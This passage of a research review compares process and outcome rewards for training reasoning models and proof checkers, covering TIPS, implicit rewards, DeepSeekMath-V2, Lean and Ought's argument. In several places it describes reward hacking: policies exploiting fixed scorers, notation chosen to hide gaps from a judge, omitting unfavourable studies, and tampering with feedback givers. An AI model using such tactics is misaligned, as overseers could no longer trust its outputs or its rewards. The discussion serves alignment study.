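For each solution, the model writes a group of such reports, and a report's credit is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the final answer is wrong and five of eight reports give that verdict. Those five each get a credit of 1 − 5/8 = 0.375, and the other three each get 0 − 5/8 = −0.625. The same credit applies to every token of a report, including the reasoning and the paragraph marks.

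A report that finds the faulty paragraph is more likely to end in the right verdict, so accurate checking gets more credit on average. But a report that marks the wrong paragraph as faulty and still rejects the answer gets the same 0.375.

The TIPS researchers support the idea with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about which steps are valid. In bits, this information is at least

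This quantity is the uncertainty about the outcome before writing, minus the uncertainty due to wrong verdicts, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step's validity were known.

If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the first term is 1 bit. A verdict that is wrong 10% of the time makes the second 0.47 bits. If the third is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. The bound can never exceed 1 bit, because the outcome has only two possible values. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution can take about 3.5 bits, because there are eleven possibilities (any of the ten steps, or no error). The bound is therefore a reason to expect the reasoning to reveal whether a solution contains an error, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can locate the error.

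The third term covers solutions whose steps and outcome disagree. If a solution cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4, a report earns 1 for accepting the answer whether it marks the step valid or invalid, so the reward never favours catching this kind of error. A report that marks the step invalid and therefore rejects the answer earns 0.

### What the training changed

The researchers tested two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Thinking version is built to reason at length before it answers, and the Instruct version usually answers more directly.

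| Checker | What it learned from | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Prompt only | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Prompt only | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained to solve problems | Correctness of its own answers | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scoring without written reasoning | Rollout labels, by Ding and colleagues' method | 61.7 |
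| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompt only | 79.4 |
| o1-mini | Prompt only | 87.9 |

The best TIPS model still scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH, where the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on rollout labels did badly.

That score also implies that the TIPS model caught some errors in solutions with right answers, although its reward gave it no incentive to do so. Experts found errors in 259 of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers. A checker that missed all 259 but located every error in the 500 wrong-answer solutions and passed every sound solution would score 79.4. The TIPS model scored slightly more, and it was certainly not perfect on the other solutions.

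Outcome training depended on written reasoning for most of its gain. It raised the Instruct model's F1 by 13.9 points when the model reasoned first, but by 0.7 points, from 47.5, when the model output only its marks and verdict. These short outputs hardly varied from one attempt to the next, so comparing attempts within a group gave little training signal.

Two annotators with doctoral-level training also read the Instruct version's reports on 60 solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47 cases and also explained it accurately in 38 of those. A correct location therefore doesn't always show that the checker understood the mistake.

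### Supplying knowledge or drawing it out

Training on outcomes could improve a step checker in two ways. It could teach the model what makes a step valid, or it could reward the model for carefully applying what it already knew about validity. Outcomes would be the source of the model's standard for validity only in the first case.

Most of the evidence suggests that training drew out an ability the model already had. The 3,200 outcome marks contain at most 3,200 bits, the same as 400 characters of plain text, which is far too little to teach algebra. Before training, the Thinking version could solve 80% of the problems in AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics competition, but scored only 52.1 when checking ProcessBench's grade-school solutions. After training, it scored 89.5. It almost certainly knew the arithmetic beforehand, so the training must have changed how it checked solutions or reported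 what it found.

The researchers also trained two older kinds of step scorer from the Instruct model, using the same 3,200 outcome-marked solutions. Neither kind writes out its reasoning. They scored 26.7 and 28.6, well below the untrained model's 63.8, and reached 41.5 and 45.3 when trained on 197,000 solutions. If the outcomes contained the standard for judging steps, these scorers should have learned more of it.

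Another sign is that the starting model matters. When the researchers applied TIPS to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model quickly got better at judging final answers, but its F1 for locating errors peaked early and then fell. They suspect it found a shortcut for telling wrong solutions from right ones without checking the steps properly. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks.

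The prompt also supplies part of the standard, instructing the model to give a 0 to any paragraph that is incorrect, unsupported or dependent on an earlier mistake. Outcomes often don't settle whether a paragraph is unsupported, since a lucky guess can be right. Although TIPS uses no step labels, its prompt contains a person's definition of a good step, which the model interprets using what it learned from human writing. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that an outcome-trained reward model agreed with human step labels it had not been trained on.

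Training a model to solve problems can also improve its ability to check solutions. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model only for correct final answers. Its problem-solving accuracy and its ProcessBench F1 rose together, and the F1 often rose first. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models that they class as trained without step labels, scored 83.5 and 83.7 on ProcessBench when prompted to check steps.

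This seems to contradict the TIPS control, in which training the Instruct model to solve problems left its F1 at 62.8, one point below its starting score, but the two experiments started from different models. Feng, Chen and colleagues began with a base model, which may have improved just by learning to follow the checking instructions, while the Instruct model had already been trained extensively. Nobody has run both procedures from the same starting model.

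A checker could also assess a solution without judging its steps, by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. This does not fully explain how strong models perform. Feng, Chen and colleagues found that QwQ-32B judged solutions correctly on 83% of the problems it could solve and 72% of those it could not. The weaker Qwen2.5-32B depended much more on being able to solve the problem, scoring 73% and 31%.

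### A test the base model could not have studied for

To test whether training on outcomes teaches a checker new standards or draws out ones the base model already has, an experimenter would need a domain whose standards the base model has not learned. An invented puzzle could have the player rewrite strings of symbols under arbitrary rules. Breaking some rules would spoil the final string, but breaking others, such as a limit of one rewrite per line, would never affect it. The experimenter would train a checker on outcomes alone, without stating any of the rules.

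If the checker learned to mark violations of the first kind, it would have learned that part of the standard from outcomes. It could not learn to mark the second kind from outcomes, however many puzzles it trained on. Giving a second checker the full rules in its prompt would show how much outcome training improves its use of a standard it already has.

The nearest evidence comes from software agents, whose tasks include searching for information and calling tools. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first bad action in an agent's record, TIPS raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points across three models, though one model got worse on one of the four task collections. The TIPS researchers attribute the smaller gains to actions being less closely tied to results, since an agent may fail because it omitted something rather than because any one action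 was wrong. The base models may also have learned less about what a sound action looks like, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Step scores hidden in an outcome-trained model

Earlier methods got step scores from outcomes without asking a model to write anything. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed. The other learns from outcomes, and the score of a solution y is

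r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference give to writing y, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises the score of solutions with right answers and lowers the score of those with wrong ones.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms for a step gives that step's reward, which the researchers call an implicit process reward. (The survey by Zheng and colleagues uses "implicit" more broadly, for any step-trained reward model built without step-level labels.)

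Suppose the reference begins 16/64 by dividing with probability 0.7, striking out the sixes with probability 0.2 and doubling with probability 0.1. Dividing and striking out succeed equally often, and doubling does worse. After training, the probabilities might be 0.735, 0.21 and 0.055. With β = 1, the rewards for the three steps are

log(0.735/0.7) ≈ 0.05, log(0.21/0.2) ≈ 0.05 and log(0.055/0.1) ≈ −0.60.

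The valid and the invalid route to 1/4 get the same reward, because the outcomes gave training no reason to separate them.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum after any step equals β log E[exp(r/β)], where r is the final score and E averages over the ways the reference could finish the solution. This is an average of the final score that gives extra weight to high-scoring endings. It lies between the ordinary average, which corresponds to a soft rollout label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard one. It is close to the average when β is large and close to the maximum when β is small. The scores therefore estimate prospects of success, using the trained model's own score in place of the answer key.

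In selecting among solutions to MATH problems, the best version of the checker averaged 50.4% right answers, against 47.8% for the researchers' reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. That reimplementation took at least 38 times as much computation as the version of the checker that used the least. Further training on step labels from rollouts brought no improvement. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are unhelpful in general, since their labels were noisy. Those labels also came from outcomes, so human step labels remain untested in this setting.

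Here too, much of the ability was present before training. A single random attempt averaged 39.1% across the three solvers. Choosing the solution by the untrained reference model's probabilities raised the average to 45.8%, and this gain of 6.7 points was about three-fifths of the total improvement.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used these scores to train policies with a method called PRIME. After each batch of solutions, a program checks the answers, the scoring model is updated on the results, and the policy receives token rewards in addition to the outcome reward. PRIME took about 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward as training on outcome rewards alone. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0% on seven tests of mathematics and programming, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. Updating the scoring model throughout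 training was important because a policy can learn to exploit a fixed one.

PRIME is a clear example of recoverable labels that speed up learning, but its scores are poor at finding errors. In the TIPS comparison, a published scorer from the same project, trained on outcomes alone, averaged an F1 of 34.5. Cui and colleagues were not aiming at validity. They consider step correctness an ambiguous reward, since an incorrect step can help a solver by ruling out an approach.

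### Does reasoning state propagation disagree?

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, concluded in the same month as the TIPS paper that step annotations remain important for locating errors. Their reward model tracks the probability p that the working so far contains no unresolved error. At each step it predicts a break probability a, that sound working goes wrong, and a repair probability b, that faulty working recovers. The update is

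new p = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

In one of the paper's examples, which simplifies 7/√75, a step incorrectly cancels a 7 from 7√75/75, although 75 has no factor of 7. Before this step, p is 0.987. The model predicts a = 0.600 and b = 0.358 for the step, which lowers p to 0.399. The next step correctly rewrites √75 as 5√3, and the model predicts a = 0.018 and b = 0.682, which raises p to 0.802.

An outcome label applies only to the last value of p, but that value depends on every earlier prediction, so training on the label can adjust them all. The model can learn from a right answer without treating every step before it as valid. A simpler method in the same comparison, which labels every step with the solution's outcome, scored 37.6 on ProcessBench. *FreePRM* (2025) also starts by labeling each step with the outcome, but adds a third category for steps whose correctness is in doubt.

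Gan and colleagues compared three versions of their model: one trained on human step labels from a fifth of PRM800K, one on outcomes, and one on both. In this test, beam search kept the four highest-scoring partial solutions at each step.

| Training labels | Best-of-N, right answers | Beam search, right answers | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
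| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |

Without step labels, the model was almost as good at selecting finished solutions but lost 9.6 points at finding errors. It also lost 7.5 points without the outcomes, so the table supports combining the two sources more than relying on annotations. The outcome data also included some judgement of the steps, because another reward model had ranked and filtered the solutions, partly to remove those that reached right answers through unresolved errors.

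The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and the same F1 measure, but Gan and colleagues' model reads a solution once and outputs numbers, while the TIPS model first writes about 1,800 tokens of reasoning. Without that reasoning, the TIPS model scored only about 48, below the 56.2 that Gan and colleagues got from outcomes. Both papers therefore found that a model trained on outcomes alone is weak at finding errors if it doesn't write out its checks.

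Neither paper measured how much a checker gains from seeing human step labels. The TIPS comparison includes one checker that did see them, ThinkPRM, which learned from human labels and a stronger model's explanations and scored 59.1. But it has a different base model and different training data, so its low score is weak evidence about the value of the labels. A fair test would train the same Qwen3 model on the same solutions, rewarding correct paragraph marks in one run and correct final verdicts in the other. The most important solutions in this test would be those with right answers but faulty steps, because only the first run would reward the model for marking the fault.

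## Mathematical proofs, where the argument is the result

A solution can earn an outcome reward despite an invalid step if the reward depends only on the final answer. In a proof task, the argument is the result, so an invalid step makes the result wrong. Whether step labels add information beyond the outcome therefore depends partly on whether the designers ask for an answer or a proof.

### One problem set in three ways

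The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a contest in which secondary-school students write full proofs. Problem 5 of the 2025 contest uses binomial coefficients, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. It asks which positive whole numbers k make

(C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

a whole number for every positive whole number n. The answer is every even k.

Half of this is easy to prove. When n = 2, the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, so the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3. An odd power of 2 leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, so for odd k the numerator leaves remainder 1 and the expression isn't a whole number. The other half is harder because the proof has to cover every n, which no list of examples can do.

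A developer could set this problem in three ways. In one version, the solver reports only how many values of k from 1 to 100 work, and a program compares the reply with 50. A solver gets the reward even if it tries a few small cases and guesses the pattern, or if it wrongly concludes that the odd values work instead of the even ones, since there are 50 of each.

In another version, the solver writes a proof, which people grade, so the guess and the mix-up both fail. In the last version, the solver writes its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every inference.

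| What the solver hands in | Outcome | What a step label could still add |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Whether it is 50 | Whether the working is valid, and where it fails |
| A written proof | Whether graders accept it | Where it fails, and qualities the graders do not mark |
| A proof in Lean | Whether Lean accepts it | Which legal steps are promising, and whether people can follow them |

The mathematics is the same in all three versions, but the validity of the working is part of the outcome only in the second and third. In the first, it is independent of the outcome.

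### From the number to the written proof

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) graded models on their proofs. They gave the six USAMO problems to eleven reasoning models, four times each, and tested the first models within hours of the problems' release. Two experts independently marked each solution out of 7, using a scheme that awarded points for specified parts of the argument. The experts saw the finished solution but not the reasoning the model had written before it.

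The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, and none of the other seven scored more than 2.0. On contests graded only on numerical answers, leading models of the time did about as well as top human competitors. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not.

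The low scores combine harder problems with stricter marking, so they don't measure the effect of marking alone. Four of the six problems have no answer apart from the proof. Problem 5 does have one. In one attempt, the model QwQ correctly concluded that all even numbers work, but then treated the task as requiring a single boxed number and gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training on final answers, which teaches models to put an answer where a program can find it. QwQ averaged 0.0 points on this problem. In the version where the answer is the number of values up to 100 that work, the same conclusion would have led to 50 and full reward.

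The models often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted it in general. Final-answer rewards encourage this habit because the pattern is usually right. An arithmetic mistake, however, can lose the reward whether the grader checks the proof or only the final answer. DeepSeek-R1 tested k = 4 with n = 7 and got 1,894,391 for the sum in the numerator, which is not divisible by 8. The correct sum, 3,395,016, is divisible by 8. The mistake led the model to wrongly reject k = 4, so checking its final answer against an answer key would also have caught the error.

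Graders' marks also leave out some judgements about a proof. Nine of the 44 attempts at Problem 4, which is about a triangle, were correct, and all nine used long algebraic calculations instead of geometric reasoning. The researchers criticize this approach because it rarely works on harder problems and explains little about the figure. A step label that favoured geometric reasoning would record a preference that a verdict of "correct" doesn't determine.

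These scores are from early 2025, and models improved quickly. That July, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, and three former winners graded its written proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

Training on proofs requires far more grading than a contest does, so developers would like a model to do it. Petrov and colleagues tested three models as graders, giving each the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked one. Experts gave QwQ's proofs a total of 1.2 points, while o4-mini gave them 7.1, Claude 3.7 gave them 18.8 and o3-mini gave them 23.8. o4-mini came closest to the experts, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. A policy trained on o3-mini's marks would have received more than half the available reward for proofs that experts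 considered almost worthless.

### A verifier that has to justify its marks

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a better grader and then used its marks as the reward. They collected 17,503 problems that require proofs, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write solutions. Mathematical experts marked a sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

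The grader, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution. It describes any faults it finds and then gives a mark. If the experts gave the proof s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward depends only on the mark, so a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if the fault it describes does not exist. TIPS has the same weakness because it rewards a checker only for its final verdict.

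To check the reasons, experts also marked a sample of the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained a second model on those marks. This meta-verifier scored each report, also 0, 0.5 or 1, on whether its faults were real and justified the mark. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by this score, so a report with invented faults received no reward even if its mark was right. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks. This improvement is weaker evidence than an expert assessment would be, because the meta-verifier itself measured it.

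The meta-verifier checks only the faults a report claims. Under its instructions, a report that finds no faults counts as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Other parts of the system have to deal with missed faults. When experts have marked the proof, the verifier loses reward for giving it too high a mark.

When experts have not marked a proof, the researchers run the verifier on it many times. If the meta-verifier confirms the faults described in enough of the reports that give the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof counts as correct. The researchers send the remaining proofs to experts or discard them. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

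Running the verifier repeatedly works if each run has some chance of detecting the error. If it detects a certain gap in 5% of its reports, and the reports are independent, then 64 reports would all miss the gap with probability 0.95⁶⁴, about 4%. But a kind of error that the verifier never detects will pass any number of checks and enter the training data as valid mathematics.

The policy that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. In full, its reward is

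0.76 × (the verifier's mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (a score for the self-assessment),

provided that it uses the required format. The score for the self-assessment depends on whether the policy predicts the verifier's mark and whether the faults it admits are real. A proof marked 0 earns nothing if the policy claims it is perfect, but 0.24 if the policy admits the mark and describes the faults accurately. For a proof marked 0.5, the corresponding rewards are 0.50 and 0.62. Only a correct proof that the policy recognizes as correct earns 1.

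For the hardest contests, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the highest-scoring proof. The system solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for months before the paper appeared, but expert grades are still much better evidence of valid reasoning than a count of right answers. The paper also reports that its policy beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own verifier judged that comparison.

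In this method, the verifier gives the whole proof one mark instead of labelling each step, much like Lightman and colleagues' whole-solution labels. It has to read the steps to decide the mark.

### A proof checker makes validity part of the outcome

A proof checker such as Lean replaces the grader's judgement with fixed rules. The user first writes the claim in a formal language. Each inference in the proof must then follow by a permitted rule from definitions, earlier lines or library theorems. The program tests each inference and rejects the proof if any fails.

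A fully formal proof contains far more detail than people usually write, and Polu, Han and Sutskever compare it to assembly code. People and models therefore write shorter commands called tactics, which search for the detailed inferences. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, so anyone who relies on a result has to check that neither "sorry" nor an extra assumption has filled a gap.

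Lean can confirm by arithmetic that 16/64 equals 1/4, but a formal proof that relied on striking out the sixes would fail because no rule permits that step. Feng and colleagues needed an axiom that an incorrect step always makes the result wrong, and in formal proofs this holds by construction. Unless the checker has a bug, every step in an accepted proof is legal, so labeling those steps as legal adds no information.

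Labels for success probability, which outcomes could supply, can still help a policy search for a proof, because a legal step may lead nowhere.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal claim, but people have to decide whether that claim means what they intended. Suppose someone formalizes Problem 5 and accidentally writes "for some n" instead of "for every n". When n = 1, the expression is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for every k, so Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof that every k has the property as written.

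Such mistakes occur in practice. The Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, a library of mathematical conjectures written in Lean, asks contributors to report and correct statements that do not match the original. Lean's public leaderboard reviews new problem statements before accepting them but verifies solutions automatically.

Reading the statements is still much less work than reading the proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader could check the translation into Lean by comparing twelve formal statements with the originals, instead of reading 249 pages.

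### Whether the formal proof matches the written one

A second gap opens when a model writes a proof in ordinary language and another version in Lean. Readers study the first, but Lean checks only the second. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The claim is true because the left side factors as (x + 1)(x − 1)². They wrote a bad proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserted that both factors are nonnegative. This factorization is wrong, since it equals −1 at x = 0, where the left side equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof.

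This is a new form of false positive, in which the claim is true and Lean accepts the formal proof, but the written argument is invalid. A policy rewarded when Lean accepts such a translation would get full reward regardless of what the written proof contained, as long as the translator could find its own proof.

The researchers found similar mismatches in a much larger case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, but the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. The Lean version also proves a different bound for another estimate, using a different argument.

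Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Lean's acceptance of the code therefore supports the theorem but does not show that the paper's reasoning is correct.

The study also argues that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so a reader can still compare one lemma with its formal version. *Unit* (2026), which describes an experimental proof checker, proposes reports that make such comparisons easier by showing where a formal proof uses each named definition and lemma. It acknowledges that agreement in these reports cannot establish that the prose and formal arguments are the same.

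### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained proofs of both kinds. It had 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The outcome for the others was still open, because experts had not yet read them to judge whether they were correct.

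A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Lean would reject a proof whose inferences depended on a sign error, so such errors are most worrying in the results without formal proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

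Other complaints would apply even if every manuscript had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Only one of the thirty had a formal proof.

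A proof that Lean accepts may still be hard to read or mathematically uninteresting. A developer who wanted a policy to write clear proofs would need readers to judge them, either step by step or as a whole. Axiom, a start-up described in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), aims to publish readable proofs alongside formal versions that a computer can check.

A proof checker also can't be used to determine where an idea came from. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. Checking the Lean code can't settle the dispute, because the code would be the same in either case.

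### Redescribing steps as outcomes, and outcomes as steps

These examples suggest a general argument against the distinction between process and outcome. Any judgement of the steps can become part of the outcome if the designers define the result as the whole record of the work. Suppose a solution has steps s₁ to s_T and a judge gives each step a reward rₜ. The sum

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

depends only on the complete record. If that record is the "final result", the sum is an outcome reward. The grader who accepts a proof only if every step is valid has made this change in practice.

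Conversely, an outcome can be redescribed as one step in a longer task. In OpenAI's release, the construction with the sign error was a result in one manuscript and a step in two others. A correct proof may be a step towards a paper, and the paper a step towards a theory that other mathematicians use. In that case, whether the proof was worth having depends on later results.

The distinction between process and outcome rewards has content even if every process reward is an outcome reward under another description and every outcome is a step. Whether a label adds information depends on the outcome it is compared with, and the question can have a definite answer once both are named, just as Leeds is north of London but south of Edinburgh. In Problem 5, the validity of the working adds information if the outcome is the number 50, but not if the outcome is Lean's acceptance of the same working.

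Redescribing valid steps as part of the outcome shows that the sentence "this system uses process supervision" is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome. A designer can add "and every step is valid" to the definition of success, but no reward changes until a person or program checks the steps.

### What stays the same under a new description

Which parts of a reward people call steps does not affect who judges, what the judge can see, or whether later consequences feed back into the reward.

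The training in DeepSeekMath-V2 could be called outcome supervision, because each proof gets a single mark at the end, or process supervision, because the verifier evaluates the argument. Under either name, a model trained on experts' marks judges the written proof without a reference solution, and an early line gets credit if the finished proof passes.

Changing only the judge can change which proofs earn reward. Experts gave QwQ's solutions a total of 1.2, while o3-mini gave the same solutions 23.8. Changing what the judge sees has a similar effect. A judge who reads the working can distinguish a valid count of the even values from a mistaken count of the odd ones, even when both give the answer in the key. A rule about permitted actions can also become part of the outcome, but it affects the reward only if the judge can see whether the policy broke it.

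The effect of later consequences is less obvious. Suppose a judge marks a proof one line at a time, and the policy can use clear or confusing notation on the first line. Confusing notation lowers the mark for that line but makes the judge more likely to miss a gap on the second line.

| Notation | First line | Second line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Confusing | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

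Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the confusing notation because it also credits the first line with the marks for later lines. If the first line were credited with only its own mark, training would favour the clear notation, even with the same judge and the same marks. Calling each line a separate task would not change the incentive unless the training program also stopped passing the second line's mark back to the first.

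This also limits the argument that a sum of step rewards is an outcome reward. The policy learns to maximize that sum only if training credits each step with the rewards that come after it. Otherwise, giving the same total as a single reward at the end could train different behaviour.

Besides the three facts, a description of the reward has to state the standard the judge applies, because the same judge can apply different standards to the same text. Shao and colleagues instructed their verifier to withhold full marks from a proof that relies on a published result without proving it, though research papers routinely cite such results. With different instructions, the same verifier could give the same proof full marks.

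## Literature reviews, where no outcome can be observed

Most questions that people take to a literature review have neither a numerical answer that a program can compare with a key nor a formal proof that Lean can check. Suppose a woman wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. If she takes them and feels better, she can't tell how she would have felt without them, and one recovery is a weak test of whether the review weighed the evidence well. Her trust in the review has to depend on how it was carried out.

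Stuhlmüller and Byun use this example to argue for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome end, developers adjust a whole system to do well on a final measure. At the process end, people divide the task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly.

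A system can have separate parts without being at the process end. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts what follows a move, and a third that proposes moves. Training adjusts all three together to increase reward, so none of them has to represent anything a person would recognize. Many systems lie between the two ends. WebGPT, for example, answered questions in separate stages but learned its search queries from ratings of the final answers.

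### One long question as many short ones

Ought's process for the iron question is roughly this:

1. Clarify the question, including which supplements and which benefits matter.
2. Search for papers.
3. Check whether each study addresses the question, covers similar people, is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has a low risk of bias.
4. Discard the studies that fail any check.
5. Summarize the rest or, if none remain, relax the question and search again.

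Ought admits that this process is far from great, but each part makes sense separately. A person can judge whether a study was a randomized trial without knowing what the review will conclude. People can therefore demonstrate or correct each short task, and the system can also learn to divide a question into parts.

Some of the short tasks have outcomes even though the whole review does not. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that reads a passage from a published paper and searches for the work the passage cites. The reward depends on whether the model finds that work. This is a proxy for finding a source that supports the passage, since the paper's author may have cited a poor source or overlooked a better one.

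### Recoverable labels without outcomes

In mathematics, rollouts can be used to recover a step's label because a program can check the final answer of each continuation. A rollout of the iron review produces another review, and there is no answer key to check it against.

In principle, researchers could randomly assign thousands of similar people to follow reviews that either include or exclude studies with a high risk of bias, then compare the groups' health years later. The results would show whether excluding those studies leads to better advice, and so could determine the label for that step. But nobody will run such a trial for every step of every review. Similarly, the outcome of a thirty-year forecast will arrive too late to train the system that made it. In both cases, step labels are the only training signal available, even if they merely estimate what outcomes would have shown.

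Other labels would stay independent of outcomes no matter how many trials researchers ran. Suppose the review correctly states that iron can upset the stomach, but cites a study that never measured this. The reader gets the same advice and has the same outcome as she would with a proper citation, so a grader can find the error only by opening the study.

Ought argues that process supervision is useful because it lets AI help with forecasting, policy and theoretical research, where outcome data is scarce or absent. This argument does not require step labels to be independent of outcomes, since a good estimate of success would be enough. The arguments about oversight have different requirements.

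### Steps that people can follow

People can approve only steps they understand, so training on their approval favours understandable steps. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with training on outcomes, which may produce a strategy nobody understands if that is the easiest way to a high score. However, supervising steps can require more expertise than measuring outcomes. Developers can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power consumption and area, but supervising its steps would take detailed knowledge of chip design.

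This argument needs independent labels because outcomes do not show whether readers can follow a step. People can inspect written steps whatever the labels measure, but Uesato and colleagues warn that those steps may not represent the model's internal reasoning.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) applies the argument to research agents, which search the literature and write reports. It proposes that every key claim should link to specific evidence, in a form that people can check with little effort. A log of the agent's searches is not enough, because it may not show which source supports which claim.

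### No reward for gaming the final evaluation

Developers who can't observe whether a review was right may use a substitute, such as readers' ratings. Readers may prefer a review that confidently recommends iron to one that reports weak evidence. Ought expects capable systems to find unwanted ways of raising such measures, eventually including corrupting sensors or institutions. If nothing in training depends on the final rating, the policy gains no reward by raising it.

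Labels computed from the rating would bring back the incentive. Suppose the policy leaves out a study that found no benefit. If 70% of the sampled endings then earn a high rating, compared with 50% when the study is included, a rollout label would be higher for the omission. The argument therefore depends on an independent label from someone who judges the omission itself. Even then, the policy can learn to take bad steps that the judge mistakenly approves.

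### No incentive to tamper with later feedback

A policy can also raise its reward by changing the people or programs that give the feedback. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that is trained on users' total satisfaction and might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, the assistant may still influence them, but the action that influenced them gets no credit for the higher ratings they give later.

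This works only if training credits each action with its own rating alone. Otherwise the incentive returns, as it did with the confusing notation in a proof.

Rating one action at a time also fails if an action can corrupt its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing two actions independently from the policy. The agent takes one, the judge rates the other, and training uses the rating only to update the policy on the rated action.

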